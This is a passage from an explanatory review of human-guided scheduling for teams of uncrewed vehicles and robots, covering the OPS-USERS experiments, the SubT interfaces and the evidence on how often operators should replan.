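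Only the operator can identify targets and approve weapon launches. When a vehicle detects a target, the operator looks at the sensor information, labels the target hostile, friendly or unknown, and gives it a high, medium or low priority.

In the launch approval window, the operator could only approve the launch or relabel the target as unknown. The designers had assumed that operators would always be allowed to destroy hostile targets, but the changing orders forbade it for the first ten minutes. An operator who reached the window during that time could refuse to fire only by labelling a known enemy as unknown, and then had to remember to correct the label. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) recommended adding a label for hostile targets that the operator may not destroy, or a reminder that the operator has relabelled a hostile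 target.

### One replanning cycle

When the scheduler finds a schedule that scores at least 5% higher than the current one (for example, at least 210 if the current score is 200), the Replan button on the map turns green and flashes, and a sound plays. The graph shows both scores.

The scheduler's formula alone determines when the button flashes, so factors the formula leaves out can't trigger it. The operator can still press the button at any time.

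Pressing the button opens the Schedule Comparison Tool. In the experiment by Cummings and colleagues, the tool and the map took turns on a single display, because the researchers had in mind an operator in the field with only a laptop. The tool represents three schedules as coloured shapes, side by side:

- The current schedule is grey.
- The working schedule, which the operator can alter, is blue. It starts as a copy of the proposed schedule.
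- The scheduler's proposed schedule is green.

The upper half of each shape is a grid that shows how much of the map the vehicles are likely to search. The lower half is a ladder with one rung for each priority level, and each rung is filled to show the percentage of tasks at that level that the schedule includes. More colour means a fuller schedule, so the operator can compare the three without reading numbers or remembering details.

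This summary leaves out a lot of detail. The shapes don't show which vehicle will do each task, since the vehicles settle that among themselves. They also don't distinguish between tasks of equal priority, so a schedule that drops the harbour could fill the ladder to the same height as one that drops an empty cove. The operator has to look at the separate display of unassigned tasks to see the difference.

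To make a what-if assignment on the imaginary coast, the operator drags the harbour into a large triangle in the middle of the screen. The scheduler tries to build a schedule that includes the harbour, and the blue shape changes to show the result. If the harbour doesn't fit, it pops back out of the triangle. The vehicles may lack the time or fuel, or higher-priority tasks may need them, but the tool doesn't show which. Clare recommended adding an explanation after participants suggested it, and expected it to make operators less frustrated with the scheduler.

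The operator then accepts the working schedule or cancels and keeps the current one. Until then, the what-if assignment is only a trial, and the vehicles continue with the last approved plan.

### Four interventions and their limits

Clare counts four ways in which an operator can intervene:

| Intervention | What the scheduler receives |
| --- | --- |
| Creating a search task | A new place to search, with a priority and a time window |
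| Replanning | A request for a new schedule |
| Changing the objective weights | A different formula for comparing schedules |
| What-if assignment | An instruction to fit in one particular task if possible |

The operator creates a search task by right-clicking on the map. A what-if assignment changes the schedule on the screen, whereas a change of weights affects every schedule the scheduler proposes afterward. If the scheduler keeps leaving out the kind of task the operator cares about, one change of weights might replace a long series of what-if assignments.

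Operators could turn five objectives on or off: area coverage, search tasks, target tracking, destruction of hostile targets and fuel efficiency. An objective had a weight of 1 when on and 0.05 when off, except that destruction of hostile targets had a weight of 0 when off, so that the scheduler wouldn't plan attacks without permission. With only these two settings, operators couldn't, for example, make tracking slightly more important than searching.

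The operator's interventions can also work against each other. When area coverage was the only priority, the vehicles ignored the operator's search tasks and explored where their own search algorithm sent them. An operator who had asked for a search of the harbour could therefore cancel it by making area coverage the only priority, thinking this would help the search.

The operator can't command individual vehicles, take manual control of the whole team, or leave the scheduler to run the mission alone. The closest the operator can come to commanding a single vehicle is creating a "loiter" task, which makes the armed aircraft circle at a chosen spot. The task still has to go through an approved schedule, but only that aircraft can do it, so the operator is in effect choosing the vehicle.

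The main argument for these limits is that they keep workload down. Clare cites an earlier comparison in which operators with many tasks had a lower workload under goal-based control than under vehicle-based control, and performance was similar. The two systems also differed in that the vehicle-based one used a central planner, so the difference in workload may not come from the style of control alone. Some participants in one experiment disliked the limits and wrote that they wished they could assign tasks manually.

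### Versions of the testbed

Results from one OPS-USERS experiment don't always apply to another, because the researchers kept changing the interface. Every version included search tasks, replanning and what-if assignments, but the prompts and objective weights differed.

Cummings and colleagues used an early version in which the button flashed for schedules that scored 10% better. The scheduler could typically find an improved schedule about every 10 seconds, but the researchers held these back and prompted operators every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, kept those three intervals as starting settings and added a dial that let operators choose any interval from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off.

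The 5% threshold comes from the experiment with objective weights, in which 30 people each flew two missions. Some had no control over the weights, some could select one objective at a time, and others could select any combination. A later experiment on trust replaced the graph of schedule scores with one that compared the area searched so far with a reference line. It also interrupted operators every two minutes with questions about performance, expectations and trust.

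### How operators used the interventions

The best record of use comes from the 60 missions in the experiment with objective weights. Clare divided each mission into two-minute intervals and averaged across all operators. At the start, operators tried a what-if assignment with 17% of the schedules the scheduler proposed. After five minutes the share approached 33%, and stayed roughly level for the rest of the mission.

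Several things could explain the rise. Operators were still learning the system, and they had more tasks to fit in as the vehicles found targets. In half of the missions, the command centre also ordered searches in two quarters of the map at the five-minute mark, which gave operators an immediate reason to check whether particular tasks were in the plan. Averages across all the missions can't separate these explanations.

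Operators had about a 50% chance of changing the objective weights for most of the mission, but only about a 25% chance between the fifth and tenth minutes. If these averages include operators who couldn't change the weights, the rate among those who could must have been higher.

Utilization fell from about 60% to 30% over the mission, even though operators were trying more what-if assignments per schedule than at the start. Part of the decline is probably because most discoveries came early, leaving fewer targets to identify later. The OPS-USERS measure counts an operator as busy while identifying targets, creating search tasks, approving launches, using the chat box or replanning, but not while watching the map. An operator at 30% utilization may therefore have been watching closely for much of the remaining time, or may have been bored.

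In the earlier experiment by Cummings and colleagues, 9 of the 31 participants disagreed with about 30% of the scheduler's plans and used what-if assignments to make slightly different ones. The other 22 ignored the prompts to replan or followed them only some of the time. The 30% figure is close to Clare's, but neither figure shows how often operators improved the plan. An operator may also use the tool well by trying a what-if assignment, seeing a worse schedule and cancelling it.

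### Signing off single tasks

Other systems let the operator influence decisions at different points. Two come from the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the U.S. military research agency. One person supervised a team of robots that searched tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for objects such as helmets and backpacks.

*Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes Copilot, a planning assistant that a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used. It mainly scheduled the steps needed to get each robot ready and into the course, such as powering it on and launching its software. Four robots required about 60 such tasks. Copilot made a new schedule about every 1.5 seconds, and also when a task ran late or the operator changed strategy.

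Nobody could approve a whole schedule that often, so Copilot required human confirmation only for particular tasks. For example, the operator had to make a go or no-go decision before a robot entered a cave, and the deployment itself was then automatic. If Copilot couldn't find a schedule that met every deadline, it relaxed some deadlines and, in critical cases, notified the operator. It retried failed tasks several times before reporting them.

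In an earlier version, the operator had to start most tasks, do parts of them by hand and confirm the results. This left less of a checklist to remember but required more interaction with the software, and it scaled poorly as the team added robots, so the team fully automated many of the tasks. Having operators sign off on individual tasks can therefore become as burdensome as having them drive the robots one by one, unless designers choose carefully which tasks need it.

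The redesigned interface put each robot's status next to its Copilot tasks, with a three-dimensional map alongside. In the first preliminary run of the final event, the team sent in six robots in 5 minutes and 31 seconds. In an earlier round, without Copilot, it had needed more than five and a half minutes per robot. The improvement is large, but it can't all be attributed to the scheduler, because the team had also redesigned the rest of the interface and spent another year developing its robots.

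As in OPS-USERS, a person made the final decision about what the robots had found. Reviewing one report of a possible object used to take about 90 seconds, and the new interface was designed to cut that to 15. The operator then had time to check almost six times as many reports, so the team could let the robots send less certain detections.

Copilot's operator could also command a single robot. Clicking on the map opened a menu for sending any robot to a chosen point or telling it to drop a communications relay there.

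### Reassigning a robot directly

*Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments* (Chen, O'Brien and colleagues, 2022) describes the interface used by the team that came second in the competition. The team's system uses an auction based on CBBA, as OPS-USERS does, but its robots create exploration tasks, bid for them and start work without waiting for the operator's consent. The operator intervenes only when something needs changing. If the operator is busy, new exploration tasks go ahead, whereas in OPS-USERS they would wait.

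Each task appears as a marker on a three-dimensional map, and lines connect each robot to its tasks in the order it will do them. Left-clicking a marker shows the assigned robot, its bid and the task's priority. Right-clicking it lets the operator cancel the task, remove it from its robot or assign it to a specific robot, even if another has already started it. In the imaginary coast example, the operator could reassign the helicopter's target to the boat.

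The operator can also draw a region on the map and raise or lower the priority of the tasks inside it, for all the robots or only some of them. Robots always do higher-priority tasks first, even if other tasks have larger rewards. Chen and colleagues preferred this to adjusting the rewards during a mission because accurate rewards are hard work to estimate even before it starts. As a backup, the operator can send one robot a list of commands or drive it remotely.

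The Ukrainian cargo-drone system from 2026 also combines automatic planning with direct control, but the operator has direct control only in the final stage of the flight.

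## What human guidance adds to the automated plan

Every intervention takes the operator time, so designers need to know whether it improves the vehicles' performance. The simplest test, comparing the same missions with and without an operator, is impossible in OPS-USERS because a person must identify targets and approve weapon launches. Cummings and colleagues therefore compared ordinary operators with a "perfectly obedient" one, who does those jobs but leaves all the planning to the algorithm.

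### The obedient operator

An obedient operator opens the Schedule Comparison Tool at every prompt and accepts whatever the scheduler proposes. They never try a what-if assignment or create a search task. Their job is otherwise the same as an ordinary operator's, so if ordinary operators get better results, the difference should come from their guidance.

In the study by Cummings and colleagues, the obedient operator usually responded in under half a second because there was nothing to decide. An ordinary operator spends longer looking at the schedules, and the vehicles follow the old plan in the meantime. The comparison therefore rightly counts the delay that guidance causes as well as its benefits. But the obedient operator gives up both search tasks and what-if assignments, so the comparison can't show which of them makes the difference.

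### A better search, but no more hostile targets destroyed

The 31 participants trained for about 30 minutes and then flew three ten-minute missions, one at each prompt interval (30, 45 and 120 seconds). For the baseline, one person flew 27 obedient missions, nine at each interval. Cummings and colleagues compared these with the 27 missions of the nine participants who replanned when prompted:

| Measure | Guided missions compared with obedient ones |
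| --- | --- |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more, but no significant difference with prompts every 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every interval |
| Share of time that found targets were tracked | No detectable difference |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The gains are all in searching, plausibly because the vehicles look only four waypoints ahead when they choose where to search. The nine operators achieved these gains while busy for 44% of the mission on average, well below the 70% at which earlier research found that performance can drop sharply.

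At the longest interval between prompts, human guidance no longer gave an advantage in area searched, because the obedient operator's missions covered more ground as prompts became rarer. The vehicles had more time to search while new tasks waited for approval. Lengthening the interval therefore increased the area searched about as much as a person's guidance did.

The lead in targets found didn't close in the same way. Cummings and colleagues conclude that the operators were better at judging where to look and when to search a place again. That is plausible because the targets moved, so a second visit could reveal one without adding to the area searched. The study didn't test this explanation separately.

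Operators had little room to improve tracking because the automation already kept track of targets 79–99% of the time. Cummings and colleagues caution that this might not hold with other numbers of targets and vehicles.

The operators who found more targets destroyed no more of the hostile ones, which is harder to explain. Cummings and colleagues describe destroying as many targets as possible as the ultimate goal, and they use the number found to measure the quality of the search. They point out that once an operator labels a target hostile, the armed aircraft follows it by a fixed rule until the order to fire arrives, so a person has little to improve. That explains why guidance didn't help with targets already found, but not why finding more of them made no difference. Perhaps the extra targets were mostly friendly, or the vehicles found them too late in the ten-minute mission.

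According to the study's abstract, people improved performance by "up to 50%". That figure is the largest gain across the measures and intervals, and it comes from nine participants whom the researchers had already found to perform better than the other 22. An average participant may well have added less, but the study doesn't compare those 22 with the obedient operator.

### A baseline that rests on one mission

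Clare's later comparisons include every participant. These missions lasted 20 minutes, and the measure was area coverage, the share of the map's 4,150 cells that a vehicle had visited.

| Missions | Average area coverage |
| --- | --- |
| One obedient mission | 56.2% |
| 60 missions by 30 people | 61.7% |
| The best 11 of those 60 | 76.6% |
| 96 missions by 48 people, in a later experiment | 63.0% |

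The two full groups beat the obedient operator by 10% and 12% (5.5 and 6.8 percentage points), far less than the 30% in the earlier study. Including everyone probably explains some of the drop. The missions were also twice as long, and a lead in coverage tends to shrink as the vehicles run out of new ground.

The 36% advantage of the best 11 missions is weaker evidence for human guidance than it seems, because Clare selected them by final coverage, so they include lucky missions as well as skilful ones. The best 11 of 60 obedient missions would also have beaten 56.2%.

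But all of these comparisons are weaker because there was only one obedient mission. Two missions flown under the same rules can end differently, since finding one target a minute earlier changes the plans that follow. The later experiment allows a rough estimate of this variation. In it, 16 of the 96 missions fell below 56.2%, which would imply a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points if coverage followed a bell curve. Some of that variation comes from differences between operators, so obedient missions should vary less. If they vary half as much, the obedient operator's true average could plausibly lie anywhere from 49% to 63%, and at the top of that range guidance would add nothing. With a standard deviation of only 2 points, the range would be about 52% to 60%, and both groups would still do better than the obedient operator.

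The best reason to believe that the average operator helped is that the earlier study, with its 27 baseline missions, found an effect in the same direction. In the later study, 80 of the 96 missions beat the baseline, but this adds little because all 80 are compared with the same uncertain number, which comes from a single mission. Ten more missions in which the operator obeyed the planner would have taken less than four hours and largely settled the question.

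The same problem affects the 16 missions (17%) that fell below the baseline, which Clare treats as a sign that operators can also make the search worse. If the true baseline were 60%, about a third of the missions would have fallen below it, and if it were 53%, only about one in twelve would have.

Area coverage was also only one of the operators' goals, and an operator could lose coverage by following an order to concentrate on something else. Other orders may have helped the operators. The command centre sometimes asked them to create search tasks in particular quarters of the map, whereas an obedient operator creates none. Part of the operators' lead may therefore come from passing on instructions that the scheduler never received. That is still a contribution, but it requires less judgement than spotting a gap in the search.

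Clare also compared what operators did in the best and worst missions. In the 11 missions with the highest coverage, operators created more search tasks than in the 26 with the lowest, replanned more often and spent less time doing it, but were not significantly busier overall. This fits the idea that search tasks send vehicles to places they would otherwise miss, although good operators may have differed in other ways too. When Clare ranked the missions by targets found, however, operators' actions did not differ significantly between the best and worst missions. The earlier study found its largest benefit in the number of targets found, so it remains unclear which actions produced that benefit.

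### Closer control, and vehicles that fail

In a 2011 comparison by Clare and Cummings, performance was similar whether operators could direct each vehicle or used goal-based control. Clare cites the comparison in favour of goal-based control, but the difference in planners may have hidden a benefit from directing each vehicle.

Direct control is probably most useful when something goes wrong with a vehicle, but the simulated missions left that out. The version of the planner that Cummings and colleagues used allowed for uncertainty about the targets, but not about the vehicles' condition or whether they would complete their tasks. Outdoor flights reintroduced some of these problems. *Flight testing a heterogeneous multi-UAV system with human supervision* describes three quadrotors and a fixed-wing aircraft supporting a resupply mission by a cargo drone. The operator entered and modified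 tasks, and CBBA divided the approved ones among the aircraft. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) uses outdoor flights to examine how vehicle failures and an uncertain environment affect such a system. These flights test how well the whole system copes outdoors, so they provide little evidence of how much the operator contributes to its performance.

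*A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments* (Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues, 2015) deals with vehicle failures more directly. In this laboratory study, 20 pairs of people looked for 20 targets with six simulated drones. In each pair, one person planned the flights while the other watched the camera feeds and labelled targets. In half of the ten-minute runs, three drones dropped out at unpredictable times.

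The human planner created the search tasks in every run. In the manual runs, they also assigned each task to a drone. In the other runs, an algorithm called max-sum proposed the assignments, using messages between the drones and a base station, and the planner could change them. For example, if max-sum sends drones A, B and C to places X, Y and Z, but the planner wants A to go to Y, the planner can fix that one pairing and have max-sum reassign the other two drones around it, which an OPS-USERS operator can't do.

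The study had no obedient operator, so it measures what an algorithm adds to people, the reverse of the MIT comparison. The algorithm, max-sum, didn't help them find significantly more targets. But when drones dropped out, planners using max-sum needed 32 fewer mouse clicks on average. They also completed an average of 5.9 tasks, compared with 2.6 without it, though the results with max-sum varied enormously between pairs. The difference in completed tasks was statistically significant for tasks that sent a drone to a single point, but not for all tasks combined.

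The effect of max-sum on workload depended on whether drones failed. In the easier runs, where every drone kept flying, planners clicked less with max-sum but rated their workload higher on a standard questionnaire (35.2, compared with 28.9 without it). When drones dropped out, the ratings were 29.9 with max-sum and 31.0 without. In interviews, some participants said they kept checking the new assignments or disagreed with them, which may explain the higher ratings in the easier runs.

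Under each planning method, every pair flew first without drone failures and then with them. Performance declined over the session, so some of the harm that seems to come from losing drones may come from fatigue. Ramchurn and colleagues balanced the order of the two methods, but they would have needed twice as many participants to balance the order of the failure conditions too.

Participants accepted most of max-sum's assignments and assigned drones by hand about five times per run, compared with about 26 times in the manual runs. They noticed that max-sum didn't account for which tasks they wanted done first or avoid ground they had already searched. Some prepared for failures, without needing any new features, by sending two drones to an important area so that if one dropped out, max-sum would give its task to the other. Counting how often operators overrule an algorithm would miss this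 kind of guidance.

### Vehicle routing, and what better algorithms might change

Evidence from outside uncrewed vehicles also suggests that people can improve a computer's plan. *Human-Guided Simple Search* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2000) describes a delivery problem in which trucks with limited capacity have to reach customers within set hours. The computer ran a simple search, and a person stepped in when it got stuck. On standard test problems, this combination was competitive with most previously reported systems. The study compared the combination with those other systems, so the result doesn't show how much the person contributed.

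*Human-Guided Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2003) reports that human guidance could improve even powerful search algorithms in user experiments. According to Clare, the vehicle-routing experiments in *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization* (Scott, Lesh and Klau, 2001) showed that intervention could lead to better results, but that people varied in how they worked with the system and how well they succeeded. That matches the wide range among OPS-USERS operators. But a benefit in planning with little time pressure doesn't show that the same person could help within seconds.

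Better algorithms, such as Whitten's global search, would probably replace part of what the OPS-USERS operators contributed. A well-chosen replanning interval could also increase the area that vehicles search by themselves, as the 120-second missions showed. Operators' gains over such an improved planner would therefore probably be smaller than the 30% and 50% in the earlier study.

Searching faster or more thoroughly can't give the planner information that only the operator receives. In the study by Ramchurn and colleagues, participants received reports before each mission, for example that there were many casualties north-east of the base, and had to turn them into search tasks before max-sum could use them. A future system might read such reports itself.

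## How often operators replan and what it does to performance

New tasks in OPS-USERS wait for approval when the operator rarely replans, but constant replanning leaves the operator little time to watch the map. MIT researchers ran several experiments on how often the scheduler should prompt the operator to review a new schedule. Very frequent prompts can cause problems, but the experiments don't identify a best frequency.

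### What a review costs

If each review of a schedule takes *r* seconds and the operator does one every *T* seconds, reviewing takes up a share *r*/*T* of the operator's time:

| Time between reviews | 5-second reviews | 10-second reviews | 15-second reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 45 seconds | 11% | 22% | 33% |
| 120 seconds | 4% | 8% | 12.5% |

Operators also have other duties, which took about 45% of the mission in the busiest OPS-USERS experiment that Clare analysed. Adding a 15-second review every 30 seconds would bring the total to 95%, compared with 57.5% for a review every 120 seconds. In the 60 missions with adjustable objective weights, other duties took only 10–30%, so operators could have reviewed much more often.

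Reviewing schedules also interrupts the operator's other work, which takes time to stop and resume. If that adds 5 seconds, a 15-second review every 30 seconds takes up 67% of the operator's time. In the first prompt experiment, operators also couldn't see the map while they reviewed a plan.

Reviewing rarely has a cost too. A task that appears at a random moment waits *T*/2 seconds on average for the next review, which is 15 seconds if reviews come every 30 seconds and a full minute if they come every 120. A simple way to combine the two costs is

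cost = *a* × *r*/*T* + *b* × *T*/2,

where *a* is the value of the operator's attention and *b* is the harm done by each extra second of waiting. If both are positive, the cost is lowest at *T* = √(2*ar*/*b*). Without measurements of *a* and *b*, this can't give an answer in seconds, but it explains why performance might peak at some middle frequency. It also shows what would move the peak. If reviews took four times as long, the best interval would double, and if waiting did four times as much harm, it would halve.

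The best interval could therefore differ between parts of the same mission. A hostile target may escape while the vehicles wait for an approved plan, so *b* is high for attacks. For area coverage, *b* may even be negative, as the obedient operator's missions suggest, in which case longer intervals are better.

### The experiment with fixed prompts

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested how replanning more often affects operators and vehicles. Each of the 31 participants flew one ten-minute mission at each prompt interval (30, 45 and 120 seconds). The order varied between participants, so practice should not have favoured one interval. The guided missions in the comparison with an obedient operator came from this experiment.

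The researchers controlled only the prompts, so participants' actual replanning could be faster or slower.

Shorter intervals between prompts made operators busier, and rapid replanning was associated with worse overall system performance. But the results depended heavily on how people responded to the prompts. A cluster analysis separated nine participants, whom the researchers called "consenters", from the other 22. Consenters usually opened the scheduler's proposal when prompted, whether or not they then accepted it.

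Cummings and colleagues warned in the 2010 paper about operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own schedule, which increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. When prompts came every 120 seconds, many participants replanned without waiting for the next one, so these missions could still involve a lot of replanning.

The consenters performed better than the other participants and had a lower workload, but following the prompts may not have caused either advantage. The consenters played more video games than average and none had military experience, while the participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes towards uncrewed vehicles. A high workload could also have kept some participants from following the prompts, because an overloaded operator has less time to respond. The researchers assigned the prompt intervals,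 but each participant decided whether to follow the prompts, so the comparison between groups is weaker evidence than the comparison between intervals.

The consenters usually replanned when prompted, so their results come closest to a test of replanning frequency itself. In a later analysis, Cummings and colleagues found that these nine operators covered less area when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every 120 seconds (p = 0.002, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference). The operators also found fewer targets with the 30-second prompts (p = 0.046). Results at 45 and 120 seconds were about the same, and the number of hostile targets destroyed didn't differ significantly between any of the intervals.

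The evidence for a drop at 30 seconds is weaker than those two p-values suggest. When the researchers tested all three intervals together, including the obedient operator's missions, they found no significant effect of the interval on area covered (p = 0.171) or targets found (p = 0.628). The difference in targets found only just reached significance and could easily be due to chance.

The consenters' utilization averaged 44% and didn't differ significantly between intervals. In the missions with 30-second prompts, spending 15 seconds on every review would alone have kept them busy half the time, so they probably reviewed faster. An operator can thus keep utilization down by reviewing less carefully, and this loss of care can't be detected from the utilization figure.

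### Letting operators choose the interval

At least a third of the operators in the first experiment had ignored the fixed prompt intervals, and about 35% of participants had reported frustration with the planner. In the follow-up, Clare and colleagues therefore gave operators a dial to change the interval or turn the prompts off. Twenty-nine people flew three 15-minute missions each, 87 in all, with the dial starting at 30, 45 or 120 seconds. All had already used the testbed without the dial, sixteen in an earlier experiment and thirteen in a 30-minute practice session just before this one.

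Operators used the dial in 54 missions, or 62%. Those who moved it did so about 2.4 times per mission.

| | Start at 30 seconds | Start at 45 seconds | Start at 120 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operators who left the dial alone | 12 of 29 | 13 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Prompt interval over the mission, mean | 65 seconds | 70 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Prompt interval over the mission, median | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 93 seconds |

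These intervals are weighted by how long each setting was in effect and exclude the ten missions in which an operator turned the prompts off at some point.

Clare and colleagues call the link between the starting interval and the later settings a framing effect, in which the first value influences later choices. Some of it is probably inertia. When the interval started at 30 or 45 seconds, more than 40% of operators never used the dial, and the median interval was the starting one. The means are much higher because some of the others chose far longer intervals. Operators were most likely to use the dial when it started at 120 seconds, and on average they then asked for more frequent prompts. Clare and colleagues suggest boredom as a possible reason.

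The starting interval also made a difference to performance:

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Area covered | No significant difference |
| Targets found | Fewest with a 30-second start |
| Time that targets were tracked | Least with a 30-second start |
| Hostile targets destroyed | Most with a 45-second start |
| Utilization | No significant difference |

Clare and colleagues conclude that performance was highest in missions that started at 45 seconds, but this holds only for hostile targets destroyed. For targets found and tracking time, they list both 45 and 120 seconds as the better settings, and for area covered, no setting was significantly better than another. The three differences in the table are all unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for each), so something about the missions that started at 30 seconds made performance worse.

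### Why replanning frequency can't explain the result

The prompt interval operators started with had no detectable effect on the average time between their actual replans (p = 0.466, so chance would produce a difference this large almost half the time). This result does not support the obvious explanation that operators who started with rapid prompts replanned too often.

The study would probably have detected a large difference, although a high p-value can also mean that a study was too small to detect one. The operators' average intervals had standard deviations of 6.5, 9.5 and 13 seconds in the three conditions. With 29 operators in each, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 8 seconds between the conditions with the shortest and longest starting intervals between prompts. Those starting intervals differed by 90 seconds, so most operators evidently kept largely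 to their own pace.

The starting interval did affect how much that pace varied. With a 30-second start, nearly everyone replanned rapidly, while a 120-second start led to a mixture of rapid and infrequent replanning. The intervals that operators set on the dial had a rank correlation of 0.325 with how often they replanned. That leaves about nine-tenths of the variation in ranks unexplained, although Clare and colleagues describe the two as closely aligned. The chosen intervals didn't correlate significantly with any measure of performance.

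The prompts may have done harm even when operators ignored them. A flashing button and a sound can distract someone who is identifying a target, and utilization doesn't measure that distraction. In that case, operators who chose longer intervals between prompts should have done better, but the study found no sign of that. The effect could still have been hidden if struggling operators were the ones who chose longer intervals.

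The timing of replans may also matter more than their average frequency. Two operators who each replan 30 times in a mission have the same average, even if one does most of the replanning in the first five minutes, while the vehicles are finding targets. The starting interval applied during those first minutes, before anyone had moved the dial.

A third possible explanation is that the missions themselves differed. Each operator flew three different missions, which Clare and colleagues describe as similar in difficulty. They balanced the order of the starting intervals but don't say whether each mission appeared with each interval. If the 30-second start always came with the same mission, and its targets happened to be harder to find, operators would find and track fewer of them even if they replanned at the usual pace. Area covered depends much less on where the targets are, and it was the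 only performance measure that didn't differ. This explanation therefore fits the results at least as well as the other two.

The workload finding has a similar problem. Neither utilization nor operators' own workload ratings differed between the starting intervals, and Clare and colleagues credit the dial with letting people regulate how busy they were. But people who replan at about the same pace should be about equally busy, whether or not the dial has any effect. In the earlier experiment, short fixed intervals did make operators busier, which is some evidence for the dial's benefit, but those operators had less practice and flew different missions. A group flying the same missions with fixed prompts would have been a fairer comparison.

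In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, an earlier account of the dial study, Maere, Clare and Cummings reported that more replanning led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track them less well. The increase in targets destroyed makes sense, since quick approvals let the vehicles start new tasks sooner. Tracking may have suffered because changes of plan pulled vehicles away from targets. The operators chose how much to replan, so the study can't establish that replanning caused either result. Still, if the pattern is real, a single score for "performance" would hide two opposite effects.

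### The best performers replanned more often

Results from the 60 missions with adjustable objective weights seem to contradict the warning against rapid replanning. In the 11 missions with the highest area coverage, operators replanned more often than in the 26 with the lowest (p = 0.003), spent less time on each replan (p = 0.022) and were not significantly busier overall (p = 0.125). Operators can replan more often without spending more time overall if each replan is shorter. For example, six 10-second reviews take as long as four 15-second ones.

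These operators received prompts at no set interval, whenever the scheduler found a schedule that scored at least 5% higher. In some missions, they could also adjust the objective weights. A replanning pace that worked well under these conditions might not work with prompts every 30 seconds.

The extra search tasks, rather than the extra replans used to schedule them, may have increased coverage. New search tasks need an approved schedule, so operators who create more of them need to replan more often. Operators in the best missions created many more search tasks (p < 0.001). Clare's later estimates for the two groups also give the best missions fewer replans per search task than the worst. Operators in the worst missions more often seem to have opened the schedule without a new search task to add.

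The shorter reviews are also hard to interpret. A skilled operator may see what has changed at a glance, but an operator who accepts every proposal without thinking will also have very short reviews. One who tries three what-if assignments before accepting a plan will have a long review. Review time would be a better indicator of skill if the researchers had also measured whether the approved plan was better than the alternatives.

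The p-values probably overstate the strength of the evidence. Thirty people flew two missions each, for a total of 60, but the analysis treated the 37 missions in the two groups as independent. If one fast operator flew two of the best missions, that person's habits counted twice. The comparison also leaves out the 23 missions in the middle. The pattern holds only for area covered, not for targets found.

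In the dial study, participants with earlier experience tended to cover more area (p = 0.052) and to be busier (p = 0.061) than newly trained ones, though both differences fell just short of significance. Together with the 60 missions, these results suggest that more activity isn't harmful in itself when the operator uses it to guide the search.

### Does performance follow an inverted U?

The inverted U that people often expect, with performance best at a moderate rate of replanning, has more support in theory than in the data. The attention costs described above would produce such a curve if waiting does harm. Clare cites the two prompt experiments as evidence that moderate intervention beats infrequent intervention.

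Clare also analysed an experiment with heavier demands, in which 31 new participants flew two ten-minute missions with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds. There were 20 targets instead of the 10 in the 60 missions, the vehicles moved five times as fast, and operators received 71% more chat messages. Average utilization was above 70% for almost the whole mission with 30-second prompts, but only briefly at the start with 45-second prompts. Area coverage didn't differ significantly between the two. Clare takes this as a sign that overload cancelled the benefit of more frequent intervention, but the extra replans may have had little benefit to begin with.

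| Evidence | What differed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine consenters with fixed prompts | Prompt interval and, roughly, the actual pace of replanning | Search was worse at 30 seconds than at 120, and about equal at 45 and 120 |
| 87 missions with the dial | Starting prompt interval | Targets found and tracking were worst at 30 seconds, and hostile targets destroyed peaked at 45 |
| Fast-paced missions | Prompts every 30 or 45 seconds | Operators were busier at 30 seconds, with no significant difference in area covered |
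| Best and worst of 60 missions | Pace chosen by the operator | The best missions for area coverage had more replans |

Only the number of hostile targets destroyed in the dial study was best in the middle, as expected, and the operators' average pace of replanning barely changed in that study. Most of the other results are worse at 30 seconds and differ little between 45 and 120. Performance could peak between 45 and 120 seconds, perhaps at 80, but three intervals are too few to tell.

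The evidence is weakest on how performance changes when operators replan too rarely. Prompting operators to replan every 120 seconds didn't test this properly because many of them replanned without waiting for the prompts.

A better experiment would control how often operators replan. It could lock the replan button between reviews so that operators replan every 15, 30, 60, 120 or 240 seconds, and pair each mission equally often with each interval. Adding distracting prompts to half of the missions, without unlocking the button, would show whether interruptions alone harm performance. This would be somewhat artificial, because a real operator shouldn't have to wait four minutes to add an urgent task. But it could measure the effect of replanning frequency directly, which the existing experiments can't.

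### More vehicles and other kinds of requests

Under goal-based control, one review covers the whole team, whereas each additional vehicle brings its own requests under vehicle-based control. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, describes a measure called fan-out that estimates how many drones one person can control. The simplest version divides the time a drone stays usefully active by the time the operator must spend interacting with it. If each drone works for two minutes and needs 15 seconds of attention, the estimate is eight drones.

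That estimate assumes that requests arrive one after another and that switching between drones takes no time. *FleetScape* notes that operators of larger fleets have to alternate between individual drones and the goals of the mission, which can raise workload and make it harder to keep track of what is happening. *GURU* (2026) reports that field studies published in 2023 showed one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, far more than eight vehicles, but the person's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. Those measurements cover the whole job of supervision, so they don't show how much of the load came from approving plans.

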